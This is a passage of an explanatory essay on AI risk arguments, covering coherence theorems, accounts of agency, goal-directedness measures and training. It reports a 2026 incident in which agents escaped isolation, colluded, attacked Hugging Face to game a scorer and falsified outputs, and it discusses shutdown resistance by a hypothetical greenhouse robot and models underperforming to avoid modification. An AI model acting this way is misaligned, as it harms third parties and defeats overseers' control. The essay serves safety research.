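Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If she cares only about states and could have stayed put, her behaviour is inconsistent, because she would have done better to remain in whichever city she values most. If she cares about histories, she may value round trips. Yudkowsky treats such circular journeys as inconsistent, so Ngo infers that Yudkowsky doesn't have preferences over histories in mind. But no coherence theorem requires an agent's utility function to be about states.

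Requiring preferences to be about states of the world also excludes some sensible goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. Nobody could tell from the state of the world at a single moment whether she had succeeded, because records of earlier years might be lost or forged. Shah suggested to him the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from start to finish, and who would not be satisfied with playing the last note and falsely remembering the rest. People who care about keeping promises, and not only about how things turn out, also have preferences of this kind.

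Even if preferences are restricted to states, an observer can't show that the traveller's are inconsistent. When she returns to San Francisco, she is older, she remembers the trip, and the sun has moved, so strictly speaking she is in a new state. More generally, the world never offers anyone exactly the same options twice, so no series of real choices can prove that an agent's preferences are inconsistent.

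People usually ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later, we call that inconsistent, even though the second offer came with a memory of the first. This is reasonable with other people because we know roughly what they care about, but it adds an assumption that the axioms don't contain. Researchers make a similar assumption when they reorder the options in a question and call a language model inconsistent if its answer changes. They have good reason to think the order shouldn't matter, but that reason comes from understanding the question.

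Ngo concludes that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is more openly a matter of judgement. He later lost confidence in the two definitions, but not in the broad argument. Every prediction about behaviour has to group similar situations together, so his point about repeated choices is less damaging in practice than it sounds. It does show that much of the prediction comes from how situations are grouped rather than from the theorem.

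### One record, two predictions

Suppose a greenhouse robot has opened a water valve at seven every morning for 100 days, and each time the soil has been damp by noon. At least two utility functions fit this record. The first is about outcomes and gives one point for each day the soil is damp at noon. The second is about actions. It gives 1 to any history in which the robot opens the valve at seven every morning it is running and does nothing else, and 0 to every other history.

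One morning the pipe is dry, but the robot knows there is a full tank nearby and can carry a bucket. The function about damp soil predicts that it will fetch water from the tank, while the function about the valve predicts that it will open the valve as usual, although nothing comes out.

Suppose an engineer plans to switch the robot off this evening, with 30 days of the season left and nobody else to water the plants. The robot could keep her out by locking the door. If it values damp soil, locking the door is worth up to 30 points and leaving it unlocked is worth none. If it has the second utility function, locking the door would spoil a perfect record and reduce its score from 1 to 0, so it leaves the door unlocked. The robot maximises expected utility under both descriptions, but only the first gives it a reason to resist the engineer.

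A third function, which scores only actions, might add a point for every morning on which the robot opens the valve. It fits the same 100 days and also makes locking the door worth 30 points. So the value of locking the door depends on whether the robot can gain points by continuing to run, not simply on whether the function scores outcomes or actions.

The developers could learn more about which of these functions fits the robot by turning off the water during a test, since the functions imply different behaviour when the water is off. Observing another 100 ordinary mornings would not help them choose between the functions.

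### Fixing the outcomes in advance

John Wentworth thinks the objection misrepresents the theorems. In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, he and Lorell argue that coherence has always been about whether a system maximises utility over some specific kind of thing, chosen before anyone looks at the behaviour, and not about whether it maximises utility over anything at all.

Wentworth has also put this reply in terms of a resource that the system can spend and generally wants more of, even if only to exchange it for something else. The system counts as preferring *X* to *Y* if it spends some of the resource to get from *Y* to *X*. If it reaches a position that it could have reached by spending less in every possible case, it has wasted the resource and is not an expected-utility maximiser in the relevant sense. Ngo's traveller fails this test if the resource is money and returning to San Francisco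 counts as ending where she started. The twitching robot fails if the resource is battery charge and it could have reached the same position using less.

Biologists know that a bacterium needs energy, so they can predict that it will swim towards food without wasting energy, and then check whether it does. The prediction is informative because it could be wrong, which answers the objection that the theorems are empty.

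The reply works less well for an AI system that nobody has built yet, because we have to assume that the system wants the resource and has no preferences about how it gets spent. The first assumption is close to what the argument for catastrophic risk is meant to show, which is that advanced AI will want resources. Wentworth thinks instrumental convergence gives strong grounds for this assumption, at least for agents that significantly affect the world, but he accepts that this argument is separate from the coherence theorems.

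### Distant outcomes

The theorems can also yield predictions if a system cares mainly about what happens long after it acts. Wentworth and Lorell compare this with electric fields. Someone who can place charges anywhere can produce any field, but in empty space, away from the charges, the field must satisfy much stricter equations. Similarly, they argue, consistency barely constrains behaviour near the things a goal directly concerns, but it constrains behaviour aimed at something far away a good deal. If an inconsistent system still maximises something, its objectives must be mostly short-range.

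The result extends to imperfect systems. Suppose a system's choices are always within some small amount of the best available. If it chooses *A* over *B* on one occasion and *B* over *A* on another, then *A* and *B* differ in value by at most that amount. A defender of the theorems therefore doesn't need to assume that AI systems will be perfect.

The result holds only if the system cares about distant outcomes. A defender can support this assumption with facts about training. Developers often reward results, such as a program that passes its tests, and this should remove most tendencies to value running in circles for its own sake. That is a good reason to doubt that advanced AI will resemble the twitching robot, but it rests on how developers train AI systems and does not depend on any coherence theorem.

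Preferences about the future can also concern the whole course of events rather than just the final state. A system that wants a town council to be in charge ten years from now could seize control, run the town for nine years and then hand it back. If it instead wanted the council to be in charge throughout those ten years, seizing control would defeat its goal. Restricting a model to preferences over final states makes it more predictive, but in this case it also excludes the safer goal.

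### Simple utility functions

Bales considers restricting attention to simple utility functions, because they may be easier to compute with or because successful agents may have a general bias towards simplicity. This restriction rules out a function that lists thousands of arbitrary twitches. Simplicity also explains why it is useful to describe a chess program as an expected-utility maximiser. "Prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss" fits on one line, while a table of the program's moves in every position would be impossibly long. Someone who knows that line, and knows that the program is strong, can predict that it will beat a beginner without predicting any of its moves.

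But a preference for simple utility functions doesn't rule out every function of Shah's kind. His construction refers to the policy, so the utility function is only slightly longer to write down than the policy. If a robot turns left at every junction, a function that gives 1 to histories in which it always turns left is very simple. The preference also wouldn't tell us whether the greenhouse robot values damp soil or the opening of the valve, since each can be written in one line. We would still need to know what the system was built or trained to do.

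### Goals and decision rules

Bales concludes that the premise can be defended only by restricting which utility functions an AI system might have. The restrictions have to be plausible for real systems, and he suggests looking for them in current training methods and in general considerations such as simplicity. The coherence argument was supposed to yield predictions from very few assumptions, but with these restrictions it requires substantial knowledge of future AI systems before anyone can use it to predict what they will do.

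He adds in a note that we also need to restrict the system's credences. Even if we know that the greenhouse robot values damp soil, it might open the valve on the morning when the pipe is dry, if it believes that this always makes the soil damp. To predict that it will fetch a bucket, we have to assume that its beliefs follow the evidence reasonably well.

Some restrictions on the utility function would make the description relevant to catastrophic risk as well as informative. Bales gives the example of a function that assigns one point to every game of chess won, with no limit on the place, time or number of games. Survival and more resources could keep benefiting a system that maximised this function, so one might predict that it would seek both. Little of that follows for a system whose utility function counts only a win in the current game, though both systems could satisfy the axioms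 perfectly.

Bales suggests that once we know this much about a system's goals, they may be more informative than the formal model. It may matter more whether AI systems will, broadly speaking, pursue goals by sensible means, and which goals they will have, than whether they fit the expected-utility model. He still recommends using expected utility, alongside informal accounts of goals and other models, such as game theory for interactions between AI systems, people and institutions. In the greenhouse example, though, we could predict the robot's trip to the tank from knowing only that its goal was damp soil and that it understood how buckets work, but not from knowing only that it maximised expected utility.

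## What makes a system a goal-directed agent?

We could predict that the greenhouse robot would fetch a bucket just by assuming that its goal was damp soil. It is less clear what makes such an assumption true. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room gets cold, a chess program checkmates its opponent, and a language model with access to a computer finds and fixes a bug when asked. People say that all three are "trying" to do something, but few would call the thermostat an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), an inventory of AI agents, acknowledges that the term has no widely accepted definition. The main accounts of agency differ on these three cases.

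### Four accounts and three cases

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in treating a system as an agent when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Taking this "intentional stance" means attributing beliefs and goals to the system and expecting it to do what would be rational given them. If we assume that a chess program wants to win and knows the position, we can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Attributing a goal to a thermostat adds nothing, because although we could say that it "wants" 20 degrees and "believes" that the room is at 18, we can predict everything it does from the simpler rule that the heating comes on below 20. A language model fixing a bug is more like the chess program. We can predict that it will look for the faulty file and rerun the tests, which we couldn't predict from any simple rule, though the prediction fails if the model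 loses track of the task halfway through.

On a rival view, an agent's internal states must include beliefs about how things are, desires about how they should be, and intentions that commit it to a course of action. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for all three in language models by examining the models' internal representations and dispositions to act. A thermostat's sensor and dial might count as a crude belief and a crude desire, but nothing in it resembles an intention. A typical chess program comes closer to having all three, because it stores the position, a way of scoring positions, and the line of play it currently rates highest.

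For the language model, there is some direct evidence. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that a goal is a state that a system settles on before it acts, can achieve by different means, and keeps while acting. They gave a model a list of small programming tasks. Just before it wrote the code for the next task, they recorded the outputs of 122 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. When they inserted these outputs into a run in a different programming language, the model carried out at least part of the same task in up to 96 per cent of cases.

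The model therefore meets Bratman's first two conditions fairly well and seems to meet the third in an unusual way. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model can't carry the state forward for long, so it keeps rereading the task from the prompt and comparing it with what it has written so far. They add that models of this size don't reliably stick to a goal when they run into an obstacle.

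*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In the paper's example, a mouse is on ice with one square to its left and one to its right. It reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it heads right, and 0.30 if it heads left.

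If the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that has learned about the ice will then head left in order to end up on the right. Adapting in this way makes it an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also produces an outcome very efficiently, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

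By this test the thermostat is not an agent. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They take the same view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Once training ends, the system's behaviour is fixed, and only retraining would adapt it.

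Whether a chess program passes the test depends on how it works. A program that looked up its moves in a stored table would fail, but one that searches ahead would pass, because it would find different moves if somebody entered a new rule for how knights move. If a user tells a language model that the delete command now only moves files to an archive, the model may use the command more freely. It would then pass the test for that change without being retrained.

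A chess program that searches ahead meets Carlsmith's standard for planning, but the thermostat doesn't. A system that can only answer questions can also meet it. But a language model doesn't meet it merely by writing an excellent business plan on request, because it may not be choosing its words to promote any objective of its own. The model that fixes bugs comes closer if it chooses commands for their effect on the program.

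Carlsmith's further condition is strategic awareness. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Neither a chess program nor AlphaGo could do this. Many language models can discuss both scenarios at length, but Carlsmith also requires a system to use that knowledge in making its plans.

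### A formal measure

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{m\in M_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log m(D\mid O_D)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

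Here π is the system's policy, which gives the probability that it picks each option in each situation, and *U* is the utility function that represents the candidate goal. *D* ranges over the system's decisions, *O<sub>D</sub>* is what the system observes before making decision *D*, and *n<sub>D</sub>* is the number of options it has at *D*. 𝔼<sub>π</sub> is the average over the situations and choices that arise when the system follows π, and the logarithms are natural.

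*M<sub>U</sub>* is a set of model policies for comparison. For every level of expected utility that is possible, it contains the most random policy that achieves that level. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) The set therefore covers clumsy pursuers of the goal as well as perfect ones, and assumes nothing about them except how well they do. For a single decision, each model policy has the form

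$$m(d\mid o)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,o]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',o]}}$$

where *d* is an option, *o* is the observation, and the sum runs over all the options *d′*. If β is 0 the model chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best option more and more reliably.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let *U* be +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model that predicts this mouse best also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires β = ln 2. The score is then

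$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2-\ln 0.5\;\approx\;-0.50+0.69\;=\;0.19.$$

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random with even odds would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because *U* predicts its behaviour just as well with the sign reversed. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, and no system scores above 0 for an outcome it can't affect.

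Because we usually don't know which goal a system might have, MacDermott and colleagues choose a set of candidate utility functions and take the highest score that any of them achieves. The result depends heavily on the set. For example, a mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, finds the cheese half the time, which is no better than chance. If the only candidate goal is getting the cheese, the mouse scores 0. If we add a function that awards a point for going left, the score rises to 0.69, although the mouse's behavior hasn't changed.

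If the candidates include enough functions about a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is Shah's triviality problem. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by restricting the candidates to functions of other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. They say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. If the candidates leave out the system's actual goal, however, the score is misleadingly low.

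A thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off scores 0.69 per reading for keeping the temperature steady, the same as the perfect mouse. MEG therefore measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, not how much thought goes into the behaviour. A chess program facing 30 legal moves could score up to ln 30, or about 3.4, for a single move, but calculating its score over a full game would be infeasible. A language model's score would depend on whether the candidate goals refer to its instructions. If it adds tests for one user and deletes them for another, it may score low for the goal of having tests but high for the goal of doing what each user asked.

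### Is the goal in the system or in the description?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) start from this dependence on the observer's choices. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece or any piece. It might want to eat the cheese now, save it for later, or stop being hungry. Each extra condition defines a different goal, and the mouse's run is consistent with all of them.

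They don't think looking inside the system solves the problem, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. A mouse might search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the weights of separately trained networks are hard to compare. Sen Sharma and colleagues, however, could identify a single model's next task from its internal activity while it was working.

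A defender of the measures can accept that the observer chooses the candidate goals but not the score. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 for the goal of reaching the cheese, even if the observer wants to see it as hungry. As with the greenhouse robot, a new situation can also distinguish between goals that fit the same record. For example, an experimenter could swap the cheese for another piece. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, so the practical disagreement is fairly small.

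Their point about extra conditions still matters for safety. The goals "fix the bug" and "fix the bug by means the user would permit" may predict the same commands in every test and make different predictions only when the quickest fix requires a password the model isn't supposed to use.

Behaviour can mislead in other ways. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. A system with unwanted goals may also behave well when doing so serves those goals. In 17 per cent of runs in one of the paper's mazes, a language model picked up a key that opened nothing, which might mean it was drawn to keys or merely confused. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with attempts to decode the model's internal map and plans.

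### Properties that need not go together

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) treats agency as a matter of degree and lists several characteristics that increase it, including long-term planning and the ability to reach a goal without detailed instructions. Arguments about risk depend on five properties that the word "agent" tends to run together. One is planning, or choosing actions by predicting their effects. Another is the horizon of a system's goals, meaning how far ahead the outcomes it cares about lie. Goals can also be narrow or broad, depending on how much of the world they concern, and they can be stable or change from one situation to the next. Finally, a system may or may not care about anything beyond the task in hand. The three cases differ on most of these:

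| | Thermostat | Chess program | Language model fixing a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | None | Searches many moves ahead | Some: picks steps and revises them |
| Horizon | The next reading | The end of the game | Usually the end of the task |
| Breadth | One room's temperature | One board | Whatever the instruction covers |
| Stability | Constant until someone turns the dial | The same in every game | Changes with the instruction |
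| Concern beyond the task | None | None | An open question |

These properties are easy to confuse with others that sound similar. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents by the complexity of their goals, such as how many steps a goal takes or how many criteria it combines. A complex goal can still be narrow, such as proving one theorem in a thousand steps, and a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, could involve the whole planet. Engineers also call a system persistent if it runs for a long time and builds up experience, which is how *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses the word. A model that is persistent in this sense could still take on a new goal every hour.

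How far ahead a system's goals extend is particularly hard to infer from its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's outcome. An observer can therefore look for evidence of distant goals by measuring MEG for nearer outcomes. But a high score for tomorrow's state doesn't show whether the system has any goals beyond tomorrow.

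### What each step of the risk argument needs

Carlsmith's first two steps are that people will be able to build capable planners with strategic awareness and that they will have strong incentives to do so. These steps require only that the systems plan far enough ahead to do the tasks customers want done. His sixth step, that losing control would be an existential catastrophe, is about value and requires none of the five properties. The steps in between require more, because they concern what the systems would use power for.

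Some minor power-seeking requires little more than competent planning. A model that has to finish a calculation by noon might take another user's computing time. After noon it would no longer need the computers, so it would have no reason to stop anyone from taking them back.

To disempower humanity permanently, by contrast, a system would have to gain power in many areas of life and hold it against people who wanted it back. It would have a reason to try only if its goal were broad and lasting enough to make that much power useful, and it would persist only if that goal stayed the same as its situation changed. Great skill at a task doesn't guarantee such a goal, since a chess program can beat every human without having any goal beyond the game. Carlsmith considers the combined effect of many systems, so no single system would have to hold power throughout, but we would still need to explain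 why each one kept people from regaining it.

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith distinguishes between an AI system's capacity to plan in pursuit of goals, what those goals must be like for takeover to make sense to it, and its overall incentives. Since planners in his sense need not have long-term or constant objectives, evidence that companies are building better planners supports his first two steps much more directly than the later ones. The goals needed for the later steps might come from training or from a user. For example, a user who told a capable planner to keep a company profitable for the next 50 years would give it a broad, long-term goal.

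## Does training produce systems that pursue goals of their own?

If a user tells a planner to keep a company profitable for 50 years, the goal comes from the user. Arguments for catastrophic risk are more often about goals that nobody chose to give the system. Whether AI systems will have such goals depends on what companies have reason to build and on what tendencies training produces in those systems.

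### Why agents are worth building

A company with a bug in its software could consult a program that only answers questions, but an engineer would then have to decide which file to look at, ask about it, try the suggested change and ask again if the change failed. A system that is given the goal and carries out these steps itself saves the engineer's time, so companies will pay more for it. According to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, agents can now complete some tasks that would take people weeks.

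This explains why systems pursue their users' goals, but not why they would have any others. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training on success also instils habits that nobody asked for. Developers have a model try each of many problems repeatedly, then adjust it so that whatever it did in the successful attempts becomes more likely. Some habits help with nearly all the problems, such as noticing that an approach has failed and looking for another. Training strengthens these habits, and a system that has them behaves as if it wants to succeed. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which found another route to the answer instead of giving up when testers had set up a security exercise wrongly.

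This is a good reason to expect persistence but a weaker reason to expect lasting goals, because a system can persist in pursuing a goal that ends with the task. For example, a good plumber tries several ways to stop a leak, then leaves once it is fixed.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that training a system to succeed doesn't settle what it ends up pursuing. Evolution favoured ancestors who had more surviving children, and one result is a taste for sweetness that people now satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners. Machine-learning researchers have produced a small version of this, called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin, always at the far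 right of the level. When they moved the coin, the character still dodged the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the far right. Reaching the coin and reaching the far right had earned the same reward in training. Varying the coin's position in some training levels made the mistake less common.

So rewarding success can leave a system with a goal its developers did not intend. In this case, though, the goal was very small and concerned nothing beyond the end of the level.

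### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, which tests skill at breaking into software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which draws on some 1,300 transcripts. Flaws in the test had made many of the tasks impossible, and the agents were looking for a way to get the automatic scorer to mark those tasks as passed anyway. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in information about the scorer. This seemed to be the main motive for about 60, while for about 30 it was finding solutions or other agents' records. Helping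 their peers was among the motives of 21. An AI system classified these motives based on the agents' written reasoning, and the investigators did not have time to check its classifications in detail.

The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their assignment. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what they did, although one agent refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), one investigator's summary of the findings, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *After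 Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions similar incidents at Anthropic and dozens more across the major AI companies.

On most accounts of agency, this is strong evidence that the systems were agents. They changed methods when one failed, and we can explain much of what they did only by attributing beliefs to them, including a false one. OpenAI had not set up any check on how answers were obtained, but the systems thought the scorer would check this, so they put great effort into making illegitimate answers look legitimate.

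The evidence for stable final goals is much weaker. Most of the agents' behaviour fits the goal of passing the test and helping other agents pass it. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and some passed on what they had learned as their own runs were ending. The project therefore continued after individual agents' runs ended, but it was still aimed at passing the test. To show that an agent had a final goal of its own, we would want to see it pursue the same thing under an unrelated assignment, or give up success at one task for something that mattered only after that task was over. METR did not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern or how it arose in training.

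### What reward leaves behind

The AI researcher Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes the common assumption that a system trained with rewards will want reward. In the usual training methods, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the system. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to bin the rubbish, such as spotting it and heading for the bin. The robot may end up with a goal about rubbish, or with a set of habits, without wanting the button to be pressed.

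Turner's argument shows that we can't assume a system will seize control of its own reward just because it is capable enough. It doesn't imply that trained systems will lack goals, and the character that ran past the coin shows how rewarding a system can give it a goal that differs from the reward itself.

The July agents' strong focus on their scores is compatible with Turner's account, though it appears to count against it. METR describes their runs as evaluations, and a score in an evaluation doesn't normally change the model, so it is more likely that earlier training had left the agents with a tendency to seek a pass from any scorer they met. Such a tendency fits Turner's account because passing a scorer is the kind of thing that training repeatedly strengthens. He may therefore be right about how reward works even if training usually produces a goal very close to reward.

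Another observation by the investigators fits this explanation. Many agents wanted to alter the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned about their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. The investigators don't know why, but they suggest that the agents may have learned this attitude in training, because OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning.

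### Services and half-hearted agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people could have all the benefits of very capable AI without building a general agent. They could instead use many services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One might design a circuit, another check the design, and others do the research that improves the services. Some would plan, but none would need goals beyond its task.

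Drexler was right that companies would sell AI largely by the task. He was less right about specialisation, since a single language model can now design the circuit, check it and write the report. The tasks have also grown much longer. More worryingly, the July agents pooled their efforts even though they had separate tasks and limited budgets. Drexler had argued that developers can prevent AI systems from colluding by using systems that differ from one another and restricting what those systems can exchange. The July agents were mostly copies of one model, and the barriers between them failed. His proposal may still work under the conditions he set, but giving each system a limited task isn't enough to meet them.

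Grace accepts that buyers want systems that pursue goals, but doubts that they want relentless pursuit. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a vast number of simple rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It reliably makes the house tidy, but never looks for a new way to do it. Many possible systems lie between this robot and an expected-utility maximiser. They make an outcome much more likely without taking every opportunity to bring it about. If relentless pursuit of a slightly wrong goal does a lot of damage, customers should prefer something milder, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in surprising ways.

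This gives companies only a limited reason for restraint. Grace concedes that customers will tolerate too much agency when other people bear the harm. Searching for new routes, which her robot does not do, also helps with hard problems, since nobody can write a rule in advance for a bug that nobody has seen. And customers' preferences have little influence on what companies run internally. OpenAI's prototype, which the company called the "highly-persistent internal model", did its damage during testing, before any customer could have rejected it.

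### Goals in plain language

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini find a more hopeful possibility in agents that store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and use a language model to reason about them. In one experiment, such an agent controlled a character in a simulated town. Its designers wrote that the character wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party, and she planned one and invited her neighbours.

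If designers can write a goal down, they don't have to find a reward that captures it, and the system doesn't have to guess it from examples, as the player that ran past the coin did. People can also read the system's plans and step in if they don't like them.

The claim about reading plans has held up fairly well. Investigators could learn why the July agents joined the attack because the agents had written down their reasons, whereas the video-game player could not explain its behaviour towards the coin. But the record is not fully reliable, since METR found that agents had falsified some of the outputs in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The cases it noticed were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

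The claim that written instructions determine the goal has held up less well. No instruction told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and one of them noted that the user had authorised only the target server. The agents understood the limits of their instructions and exceeded them anyway. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini wrote before developers relied so heavily on rewarding models for success at long tasks. That training can give a model tendencies of its own that compete with its instructions.

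### How hard do models try?

The July agents went to great lengths, but not every capable model does. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement is off by around 10 per cent, so it has to measure each block repeatedly to find the tallest.

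The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it chose blocks with the same accuracy, and compared this with the towers it actually built:

$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities}-\text{random result}}$$

Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, that the model could average 17.4 cm if it measured as carefully as it can, and that it actually averages 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over random out of a possible 2.4 cm, so its score is 0.5. A model that measures badly but uses all of its ability scores 1, so a low score reflects unused ability rather than low ability.

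Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks, with three to five blocks and 30 runs of each setting. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. The best two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close enough that their shortfall may be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a remark that it should probably measure each block several times, but it then measured each one only once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed far below its ability.

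These results support Grace's view that a system can be capable without pursuing its goal very hard. However, a low score doesn't show that a model has no other goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. The tests also date from March and April 2025, and the study left out reasoning models because those models often made up the results of their own actions. It therefore provides little evidence about how hard the newest agents try.

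### Consistent errors and random ones

When a model does something its developers didn't want, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or it may be erratic. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) try to tell these apart by asking a model the same question many times and splitting its error into bias and variance. Bias is the error in its average answer, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average.

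Imagine two models that answer ten yes-or-no questions ten times each, and that both get 90 of their 100 answers right. The first always gets the same question wrong. The second gets each question wrong once. One version of the split uses the Brier score, which counts 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. If a model gets a question wrong with probability *p*, then

$$\underbrace{2p}_{\text{error}}=\underbrace{2p^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{2p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

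Adding up the ten questions gives:

| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Second model | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence". They measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 answers per question. The tasks included science questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. In larger Qwen3 models, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions but the same or a larger share on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response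 nearly every time.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate, step by step, a procedure that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had lower bias and variance, but bias fell faster. They infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. They predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

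If this is right, it makes the later steps of Carlsmith's argument less likely. Disempowering humanity would take many actions, and a system that becomes more erratic as it goes on would probably fail to complete them.

But the measure can't show whether a model's behaviour makes sense within a single attempt. Suppose the second model's mistakes all came in one of its ten sessions, in which it answered every question wrongly to seem less capable. It would still get each question wrong once in ten, so variance would still account for 90 per cent of its error. Arghal and colleagues cite research in which models underperformed in tests, arguably to avoid modification. A model could pursue a harmful goal coherently in one attempt out of ten and still look erratic by this measure.

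The tasks were also ones where the score matched what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve. The July incident looks more like that case. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, METR found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in. The agents had read one another's messages, so their decisions were not independent, but their behaviour was hardly random.

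Random errors also matter less if something corrects them. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They note that an agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo an action and try again. The July agents partly made up for this by pointing out some of one another's mistakes and taking over work from agents that had stopped responding, so their project could continue even when individual agents failed.

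## Do most possible goals give an agent reason to seek power?

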